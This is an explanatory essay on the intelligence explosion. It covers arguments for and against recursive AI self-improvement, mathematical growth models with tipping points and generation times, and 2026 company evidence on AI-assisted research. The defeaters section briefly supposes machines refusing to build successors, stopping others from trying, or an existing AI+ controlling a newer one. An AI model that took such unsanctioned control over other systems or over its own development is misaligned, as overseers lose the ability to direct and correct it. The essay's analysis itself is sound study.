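In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence on how quickly intelligence gets harder to improve. His central question is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its gains to improve itself. Very low returns would produce what he calls an intelligence fizzle. Suppose a machine's improvement is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work, it gains about 6.908 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, the gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds change it by less than a thousandth of a unit.

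Yudkowsky argues that human evolution doesn't fit this pattern. If each improvement in the brain had been far harder than the last, the later changes should have taken much longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not require a brain a hundred times larger, or take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better organisation.

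Natural selection improved brains, but better brains did not make natural selection more effective. A machine that redesigned itself would become a better designer as it improved. Yudkowsky argues that if an unintelligent process of constant strength could make steady progress, a process that grew stronger with each improvement should accelerate. A machine too weak to make important improvements to itself would instead get stuck. He therefore expects machines either to stall or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

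The evolutionary record is hard to interpret, and Yudkowsky calls his own short version "incredibly oversimplified". Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could have hidden a rise in the difficulty of improving it. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom discuss applies here too, though on Carter's model it probably hides no more than one very hard step in this period. Brain size is also an indirect measure. Yudkowsky takes its growth as evidence that extra brain tissue became more useful for survival and reproduction, perhaps because of better wiring, not as a measure of how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

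A more serious gap is that the record ends at human level, where the amplification premise starts to apply. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply just beyond that point. He also thinks human brains leave plenty of room for improvement, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The record is good evidence against a fizzle below human level, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback would be above it, or how hard it would be for engineers to do what evolution did.

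### Where self-improvement could start

Walsh asks why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point. Human intelligence varies widely, and he asks whether the machine must surpass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they were less special than they thought, and Walsh expects AI to do the same. He also rejects the reply that humans are special because they can design intelligence, since it assumes they are clever enough to build a machine that can start runaway improvement, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

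He is right that nothing guarantees a threshold at the human level, but Chalmers's argument doesn't need one there. A less intelligent machine could start the process if it were good at improving itself, and a machine somewhat above human level might still fail. Yudkowsky likewise thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine is far more capable than it needs to be to start the process. The human level matters mainly because humans now do the research. A machine that can do their jobs can add to their work, whether or not the feedback is yet strong enough to cause runaway improvement. An explosion might therefore start at a different level of intelligence, but this objection gives no reason to think there won't be one.

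Another objection, which Walsh considers among the strongest, is that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. A neural network that gets better at recognising speech doesn't thereby get better at designing neural networks. People also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general. Average raw scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the last century. Machines might have the same difficulty and never improve their basic abilities by more than a fraction.

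If this were true of every machine, machines couldn't keep building better ones, and there would be no intelligence explosion. It is true of a speech recogniser, but designing learning algorithms is also a task, and a machine can be built or trained to do it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked on problems in machine learning, though not well enough to satisfy the experts. People can't rewire their own brains or make ten thousand experimental copies of themselves, so their slow progress may not be a good guide to what machines could do. Walsh's distinction does mean that high scores on mathematics or language don't show that a model can improve the methods that produced it.

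### Minds that depend on a civilisation

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued against an intelligence explosion in a widely read essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to Crivello's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet starts by claiming that general intelligence does not exist. He argues that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. At present the environment limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and most of what people call their intelligence is stored in their civilisation. A machine with a better brain might therefore achieve little more than a person with the same surroundings.

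Much of this is plausible. A statistician who works out whether a drug helps patients relies on hospital records, software, colleagues and mathematics that other people developed, and she couldn't do it with her brain alone.

Chalmers answered Heylighen that engineers could supply the missing body and company, and that answer applies here too. A language model also starts with much of human civilisation's written knowledge. The tools and institutions around it can improve, perhaps with help from better machines. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't rule out growth, though it makes a sudden leap by one isolated machine less likely. If progress depends on new laboratories and experiments, an explosion would go no faster than the laboratories could be built and the experiments run.

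Chollet also makes an empirical argument, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He concludes that no single person can do so in a lifetime.

But most of those people never tried, and nearly all of them lived before computers existed. Someone in 1900 could have used the same reasoning to argue that nobody would ever build an aeroplane. Chollet may still be right that a lone person can't design a superior intelligence, but AI companies employ thousands of people who build on earlier work, and a machine would have that work to build on too. The failure of individuals therefore doesn't show that a group of people or machines must fail.

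### What would slow an explosion

An explosion needs strong feedback, but its speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow. Most neutrons appeared almost at once, but about 0.6 per cent came later, from the breakdown of other atoms. Without these late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because growth depended on them, the number of neutrons took two minutes to double. If the neutrons that appeared almost at once had been enough to give an average of 1.0006 by themselves, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

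In AI, bottlenecks could likewise slow each round. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. One process that resists improvement can delay the whole cycle, as in Amdahl's formula.

Machines might get round some of these delays. An intelligent machine could look for another way to make progress when something slowed it, unlike the uranium in a reactor, which doesn't push out the rods that absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Yudkowsky expects such a machine to prefer gains that it can quickly reinvest. An investment that multiplies capacity by 1.001 in an hour would, if the gains were reinvested every hour, multiply it by about 6,300 in a year, which is far more than an investment that multiplies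 capacity by 100 over the same year. A machine would therefore have reason to improve its software before building chip factories. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers a feedback loop of this kind with a constant amount of hardware. If such an explosion is possible, limits on chip production would not prevent it.

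Bottlenecks usually limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, but a permanent one would also limit its size. Getting around a bottleneck requires a good enough substitute, and there may not be one. If software improvements ran out and machines had to wait for new chip factories, each cycle of improvement could take years. If something essential couldn't improve at all, growth would eventually stop.

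Yudkowsky contrasts a sudden explosion with what he calls an intelligence combustion, in which machines gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually double at a rate between once a month and once a year. Even at one doubling a year, an economy would become about a thousand times larger in a decade. But no single machine would improve itself far beyond the rest of the world before anyone could react.

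### How high it could go

The entry on the intelligence explosion at LessWrong, an online forum, describes feedback that continues until it reaches some limit, presumably far above the human level. Thorstad argues that physical limits could matter much sooner. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and packing in more of them makes it harder to supply power without overheating. New chip factories already cost billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may find ways around some limits, but expects growth to slow while they look.

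Walsh suggests that intelligence might have limits that arise from its own complexity and that physics alone might not reveal. He compares them to a limit on social relationships. The size of a primate species' social groups is related to the size of its brain, and the relationship suggests that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that people are close to a limit on intelligence, or far below it. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the maximum. The objection would block an intelligence explosion only if the limit were close to human level, and neither of them can say where it is.

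Computational complexity also limits what faster machines can do. Suppose an engineer has to test every combination of possible changes to a design to find the best one. Each additional change doubles the number of tests, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more changes. Walsh adds that some problems cannot be solved by any computer, however powerful.

But people face these problems too, and they still design useful things without finding the best possible design. Chalmers argues similarly that even if human brains are subject to the limits on what ordinary computers can compute, intelligence can still vary enormously within those limits, from mice to Einstein. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without solving every hard problem. Walsh accepts that many of the limits apply to worst cases and that approximate methods often work, though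 he expects even those methods to fail on some problems. Complexity could also slow self-improvement if finding better designs became much harder at each step.

Critics and supporters sometimes mean different things by an intelligence explosion. Walsh argues against exponential growth far beyond human intelligence, but still expects machines to surpass people. Thorstad argues against a long period of growth that would leave machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He notes that growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to raise intelligence a thousandfold, so even exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion.

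Rapid early growth doesn't guarantee that growth will last. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that became infinite in 2026. Population growth later slowed, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. But he also says diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. If he is right, machines could still improve themselves several times over before the process slowed.

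### Defeaters

Machines that could build better successors might not do so. Chalmers divides the possible reasons into situational defeaters, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational defeaters, in which people or machines decide against it. He points out that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources such as energy, but he expects energy to last for many generations of machines.

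He considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. Governments might ban the research, or people might lose interest in it. The machines might also decide that creating successors was against their interests, or their designers might have made them unwilling to create any. Some machines might stop others from trying.

One possible reply is that a single AI+ determined to build better machines would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be true if that machine comes first, but any AI+ systems that already existed might be able to control it. A lasting ban would also have to hold everywhere. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first.

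## The mathematics of the tipping point

Self-improvement can fizzle out, proceed steadily or run away, depending on how much each gain speeds up the next. The simplest equation that covers all three cases is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the ability of AI systems and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it grows. The constant *k* sets the general pace. The elasticity *r* measures the strength of the feedback: when *A* rises by 1 per cent, d*A*/d*t* rises by about *r* per cent.

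### One equation, three outcomes

Suppose that *k* = 1 and that *A* = 1 at the start. The solutions for three values of *r* are:

- *r* = 0.5 gives *A* = (1 + *t*/2)²
- *r* = 1 gives *A* = e^*t*
- *r* = 2 gives *A* = 1/(1 − *t*)

| Time *t* | *A* if *r* = 0.5 | *A* if *r* = 1 | *A* if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
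| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

Ability keeps rising when *r* = 0.5, but its percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(*r* − 1), falls. By the time *A* reaches 100, this rate is a tenth of its starting value if *r* = 0.5, unchanged if *r* = 1, and a hundred times higher if *r* = 2. The tipping point is therefore at *r* = 1. Bostrom's two examples fit the same equation. Constant recalcitrance means *r* = 1, and recalcitrance that halves whenever intelligence doubles means *r* = 2.

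Moravec showed that *A* becomes infinite in a finite time if *r* is above 1. This takes a time of 1/((*r* − 1)*g*), where *g* is the initial growth rate. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that the same formula gives the longest possible time if growth is at least as fast as in the equation. They also prove that *A* cannot become infinite in a finite time if *r* is 1 or less and *k* stays bounded.

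Close to the tipping point, a small error in *r* changes the date enormously. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that someone who is certain that *r* exceeds 1, but can't rule out values arbitrarily close to 1, should expect an infinite wait on average. Every possible value of *r* gives a finite date, but the dates for values near 1 are so remote that they make the average infinite.

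### Replacing human researchers with AI

The equation doesn't explain where *r* comes from. Many recent papers derive it from a model of research that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, *A* is the stock of technology or ideas, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many people. If λ = 0.8, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.74 times faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as fish do in Thorstad's pond.

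If the number of researchers stays fixed, the power of *A* is 1 − β, which is less than 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth slows in percentage terms. Jones explained steady technological growth by a growing population, which supplies ever more researchers. Growth is steady when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort gives an estimate of λ/β.

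AI could supply the extra researchers much faster than population growth does. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out the step in a paper of August 2026, Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* measure how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

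d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1 + λ − β)

This is the first equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each gain more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, the power of *A* is 0.5 while a fixed number of people do the research, and 1.3 once AI does it. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. (Several papers, including the one by Chan and colleagues, use the letter *r* for λ/β instead. That ratio would be 1.6 here, and it exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

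According to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the usual inference from history is that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, λ/β appears to be above 1, and an explosion should follow once better algorithms themselves supply the labour. Limits on how much research can run in parallel add another parameter, so past growth rates are no longer enough to determine whether an explosion would follow. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an explosion would be.

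More compute raises *k* but doesn't change *r*, so it can bring an explosion forward but can't cause one if λ is below β. Likewise, if a company permanently moved half of its AI researchers to safety work, growth would take 1.74 times as long to reach infinity with λ = 0.8. Li and colleagues show that moving a share that keeps rising with *A* can lower *r*. With the exponents above, growth would be only exponential if the company had moved 58 per cent of the researchers by the time *A* had risen tenfold and 93 per cent by the time it had risen a thousandfold.

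Ord points out that this model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because a rise in *A* means more researchers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares such gains to population growth among automated researchers, and treats growth in the share of research tasks AI can do as a separate kind of progress. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for capability gains, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to *A*. They think this may understate the gain, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord likewise treats the labour model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

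### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the power-law equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of equation. He replaces *kA*^*r* with any function *f*(*A*), so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up these times gives the wait for an infinite *A*:

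*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from the starting level to infinity

Growth reaches infinity in finite time if this integral is finite and *f*(*A*) never falls to zero. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting value of 1, the integral equals 1, which agrees with the table. For *f*(*A*) = *A*, the integral is infinite.

It is also infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, although *A* then grows faster than any exponential. If *A* starts at 2, it is about 7 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4, but it is always finite. Ord thinks a process like this is possible. For example, each AI researcher's contribution might grow with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. In 2003 Kurzweil preferred this equation to Moravec's for a similar reason, and because he found it hard to see how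 a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

*A* can also stay small until just before it becomes infinite. If *f*(*A*) = e^*A* and *A* starts at 0, *A* becomes infinite at time 1 but is only about 21 a billionth of a time unit earlier.

With smooth growth, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, because raising the logarithm in *A* log *A* to a power even slightly above 1 makes the integral finite. Ord would have considered this range a minor detail if real improvement were smooth.

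### Improvement in rounds

A company can't use a better model until it has designed, trained and deployed it. The smooth equations leave out this delay, so every gain contributes to the next immediately. Ord compares the real process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI, a step can take months or years.

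Suppose each round takes one unit of time and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, the values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

The next value is about 3.3 million, and after ten rounds the number has more than 200 digits. But it is still finite at any date, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds come before that date. The solution to the smooth equation with the same rule grows to infinity as *t* approaches 1, when this process has only reached 2.

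The difference comes from how often the gains compound. Ten rounds, each a tenth as long and adding a tenth of *A*², would bring *A* to 6.13 at *t* = 1. More and shorter rounds would bring it higher still, but *A* could become infinite only if the number of rounds were infinite.

Ord writes *T*ₙ for the generation time of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ for the gain it brings. His main theorem says that *A* has a singularity if and only if

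- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … has a finite sum, and
- Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … adds up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, *A* never passes a finite limit. If the times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and together they raise *A* above every finite level.

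Solomonoff's and Moravec's models can meet the first condition because faster computers shorten the wait for the next improvement, as they do in Yudkowsky's example.

Shrinking rounds don't necessarily produce a singularity. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the length of a round approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit. Larger gains per round can't make up for this. Ord imagines that every such round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, and *A* then grows almost unimaginably fast but never becomes infinite. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years. Adding only 1/*n* to *A* in each round is then enough for a singularity, because those gains have no finite sum.

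A falling doubling time can wrongly suggest a singularity. In the sequence above, *A* doubles almost eleven times during the round that takes it from 1,806 to 3.3 million, and more often in each later round. The doubling time falls towards zero, but the generation time never changes and there is no singularity.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a smooth equation in which AI labour depends on an earlier value of *A*. Any fixed delay removes the infinity, however strong the feedback. With a delay of three months and λ/β = 1.386, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Their proof applies only if all the AI labour is delayed, so it doesn't rule out a singularity if some of the feedback is instantaneous.

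Very fast feedback most plausibly comes from small changes. Ord estimates that a loop can take decades if it needs a new way of manufacturing chips, months if it needs better training methods, and seconds if an agent only rewrites the software around a fixed model. But an agent that keeps rewriting that software would probably run out of useful changes unless the model improved too. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time for the whole process could come arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, strong feedback would normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach a singularity.

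Progress could still be fast. If each round in the sequence took three months, *A* would rise 1,806-fold in a year. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### The phases of an explosion

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, growth should pass through several phases. Ord describes a version in which each round multiplies *A* by the same factor:

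1. Human researchers do the work, and *A* grows exponentially at a modest rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the rounds. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
4. *A* approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Suppose, for example, that each round improves *A* by 10 per cent. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If this continued forever, *A* would be infinite after exactly ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach this minimum after about nine years and two months, when *A* is nearly ten times its starting value. From then on, *A* roughly triples each year. At ten years, it is about 23 times its starting value instead of infinite.

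To produce the plateau, modellers subtract a term that is negligible at first. The usual version is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

where *K* is the height of the plateau. If *K* is a million and *A* is 1, the second term is a millionth of the first, and nobody could detect it. When *A* reaches half a million, it cancels half of the growth.

The limit might come from intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and would find chaotic systems hard to predict. But growth could stop at a much lower level if silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data reached their limits first. The system might also become too complex to improve further. Ord therefore objects to assuming that an explosion ends with a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. Two explosions might also end at different levels.

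### The tipping point and the singularity date

The tipping point is where progress starts to accelerate without more outside inputs, while the singularity date is when the equation stops giving finite answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time.

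Adding up the strengths of the feedback loops shows whether progress has reached the tipping point, which is a total of 1. Better algorithms affect the search for further ones directly, usually by making them harder to find. They also improve AI models, which help with the search. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose the direct effect has an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in algorithms makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the search by 0.4 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82, which is below the tipping point. If models became more useful in the search and the 0.4 rose to 0.7, the total would be 1.06, which is above it.

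Growth need not change dramatically at that moment. Suppose *A* is growing at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year when *r* rises from 1 to 1.2 and stays there. According to the equation, *A* becomes infinite ten years later. Yet in the first year it grows by 69 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if *r* had stayed at 1. After five years *A* is 32 times its starting value, compared with 12 times if *r* had stayed at 1, and after nine years it is 100,000 times, compared with 90.

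Acceleration can also stop after it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the elasticities need not stay constant. Human judgement, compute or data could become a bottleneck and weaken the feedback, leading to only a temporary growth spurt. Algorithms might even keep improving ever faster while the models' abilities stopped accelerating, for example if those abilities had a hard ceiling. Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually fall below the threshold because AI will run into physical limits.

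Ord isn't sure whether anyone in the field believes that ability will become infinite on the singularity date. Like Solomonoff, he treats the date as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. Even if *A* levels off at a million times its starting value, an equation with a singularity might describe most of the rise better than an exponential would. Step 4 requires only that progress pass the tipping point and keep accelerating for long enough.

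### What measurements can show

The blow-up condition depends on *f*(*A*) at every level up to infinity, but researchers can measure it only over the range AI has already reached. If the growth rate followed *A*² until *A* reached a million and was proportional to *A* from then on, measurements below a million would suggest an approaching singularity, but *A* would never become infinite. If the growth rate instead followed √*A* up to a million and *A*² afterwards, the measurements would suggest that percentage growth was slowing, but the singularity would follow almost immediately after the change.

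Ord concludes that measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers make strong assumptions about the shape of *f*. Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't imply an explosion. If *A* grows at 10 per cent a month, then 20, then 30, and the pattern continues, *A* grows super-exponentially, roughly as e^(0.05*t*²) with *t* in months, but always remains finite.

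He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests watching how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. He thinks it might be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic, and propose that companies estimate the elasticity from their logs of power use, data and test scores, then use it to check whether a runaway is possible. Their stronger argument for ruling one out relies on physical limits, which apply to the future as well as the past. For instance, erasing one bit of information requires a known minimum of energy, so a data centre using a gigawatt at room temperature could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. This limit prevents infinite growth while power is capped, but it is so far above what present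 chips can do that it would still allow enormous growth.

Assuming that growth follows a power law makes the task easier, but Li and colleagues show that the answer may still come late. In their model, separate improvements arrive at random times, and an observer has to decide whether the rate is steady or increasing. The observer already knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next, which is more than anyone knows about AI. If each improvement doubles *A* and *r* is 1.39, then by their approximate formula the observer needs about eight improvements to keep the risk of error at 5 per cent. After nine, only about 9 per cent of the originally expected time to the singularity is left.

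Randomness doesn't change whether their process blows up, but it makes the date uncertain. If the next doubling is due in three months on average, the singularity is 12.7 months away on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes within 6.4 months and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 21. As the singularity gets closer, these times shrink in proportion, so the date stays just as uncertain relative to the time left.

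### When the measure makes the infinity

There is no agreed unit for *A*, and the choice of unit can affect the conclusion. A logarithmic scale, like the one used for chess ratings, can turn exponential growth into steady growth, so whether growth is "super-exponential" depends on the measure as well as the machine. A singularity remains after this particular change, because if *A* becomes infinite, its logarithm does too.

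Elasticities are less robust. Jafari and colleagues say that theirs stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the individual test losses, but adding a constant to the overall score changes it. For example, if the score is *A* = e^*t*, the elasticity is exactly 1. Adding 10 to every score raises the elasticity at the start to 11, although the machine is the same. The effect fades as the scores rise, but it may still be large over the finite stretch of data that researchers have.

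Some changes of measure remove the singularity. Suppose a system starts out making one mistake an hour, and its error rate falls linearly to zero over a year. The average number of hours between mistakes is then 1/(1 − *t*), with *t* in years. This is the solution for *r* = 2, and it becomes infinite at the end of the year. The error rate, however, only reaches zero, which means that the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

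Ord borrows a distinction from physics for such cases. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 give infinities at both the event horizon and the centre of a black hole. Physicists later found that the infinity at the horizon was a coordinate singularity, which disappears when they describe positions differently. The one at the centre was an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes.

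METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. A model with an infinite horizon could complete tasks of the kind in METR's test, however long, without failing. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another model might do harder tasks with far less compute. Because the horizon measures a duration rather than a speed, an infinite horizon wouldn't by itself shorten the next round of improvement.

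A singularity in computing efficiency would matter more, because it would give AI systems unlimited effective compute. Ord thinks this would solve many problems, but present methods might still get stuck on tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers, such as choosing a research question.

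## Whether the feedback is strong enough today

AI companies already use AI systems to help build new ones, so step 3 of the singularity argument is at least partly true. Step 4 also requires the feedback to be strong enough to pass the tipping point. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views. Some observers see the early stages of the loop Good described, while others see people using a better tool, as when digital spreadsheets replaced paper.

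### What the companies report

Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and publish. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. The share of the company's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

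These figures show how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the research goes. If writing code took up a fifth of a researcher's week and AI did all of it instantly, the research would go only 1.25 times faster, by Amdahl's formula. Agents may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, or use more lines to do the same job.

Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The comparison is relevant to judgement, the weakest area for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, although making one good decision is probably easier than noticing that a whole project has gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't claim to have closed the loop, the stage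 at which agents could build and train the models themselves. The timeline in its *When AI builds itself* puts that stage in an unspecified future year.

Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is a large rise in demand, but the share could now be 1 per cent or 50. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But its tests include debugging problems from its research that GPT-6 Astra fails and that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

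### What one point on the index is worth

Cunningham and colleagues, a team led by Tom Cunningham of METR, try to turn such evidence into an estimate of the feedback itself. Their main loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models and back. The team rearranges the condition for the tipping point, a total elasticity of 1, into a product of three elasticities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

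The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve, in the long run, for each 1 per cent rise in research effort. As in Jones's model, the team estimates it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 study found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level fell by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency tripled. Research staff and the compute for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

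The team measures how algorithms affect capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results. Among past models, doubling the training compute was associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, which is a slope of 6.5 against the natural logarithm of compute. The team assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

The 15 per cent threshold follows from these two numbers. Raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). With a return of 1, research effort must then also rise by about 15 per cent for algorithms to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Progress accelerates if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than this, and slows if the increase is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so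 Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured the effect of capability on research, so the team makes a rough estimate. It starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

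The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56, or a little over half of what the tipping point requires. (The team works in logarithms. If the gains are compounded in the ordinary way, the threshold is nearer 17 per cent, and productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the 16 points.)

### How far the estimate could move

The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only 4 per cent per point. The fourfold figure also covers only what people get done, and research depends on compute too. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by only about 59 per cent (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59), or 3 per cent per point.

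But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. The team points out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect rose steadily from nothing at the start of the period to 17 per cent per point at the end, the average would still be about 9 per cent, but the latest model would already be past the threshold.

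The threshold is uncertain too, mainly because studies disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Putting four of the estimates that the team lists into its formula, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
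| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, even the team's 9 per cent would make the feedback strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

The effect of capability on research can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers equals the percentage by which research rises when it adds 1 per cent more AI labour. Studies from 2023 imply that a one-point gain on the index is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the model. If the gain is worth 30 per cent more copies, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the tipping point. At 15 per cent, the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The actual share is unknown,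 but the team thinks it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which suggests that the loop is well below the tipping point. However, the 2023 studies predate today's agents, which can do tasks that no number of earlier models could have done.

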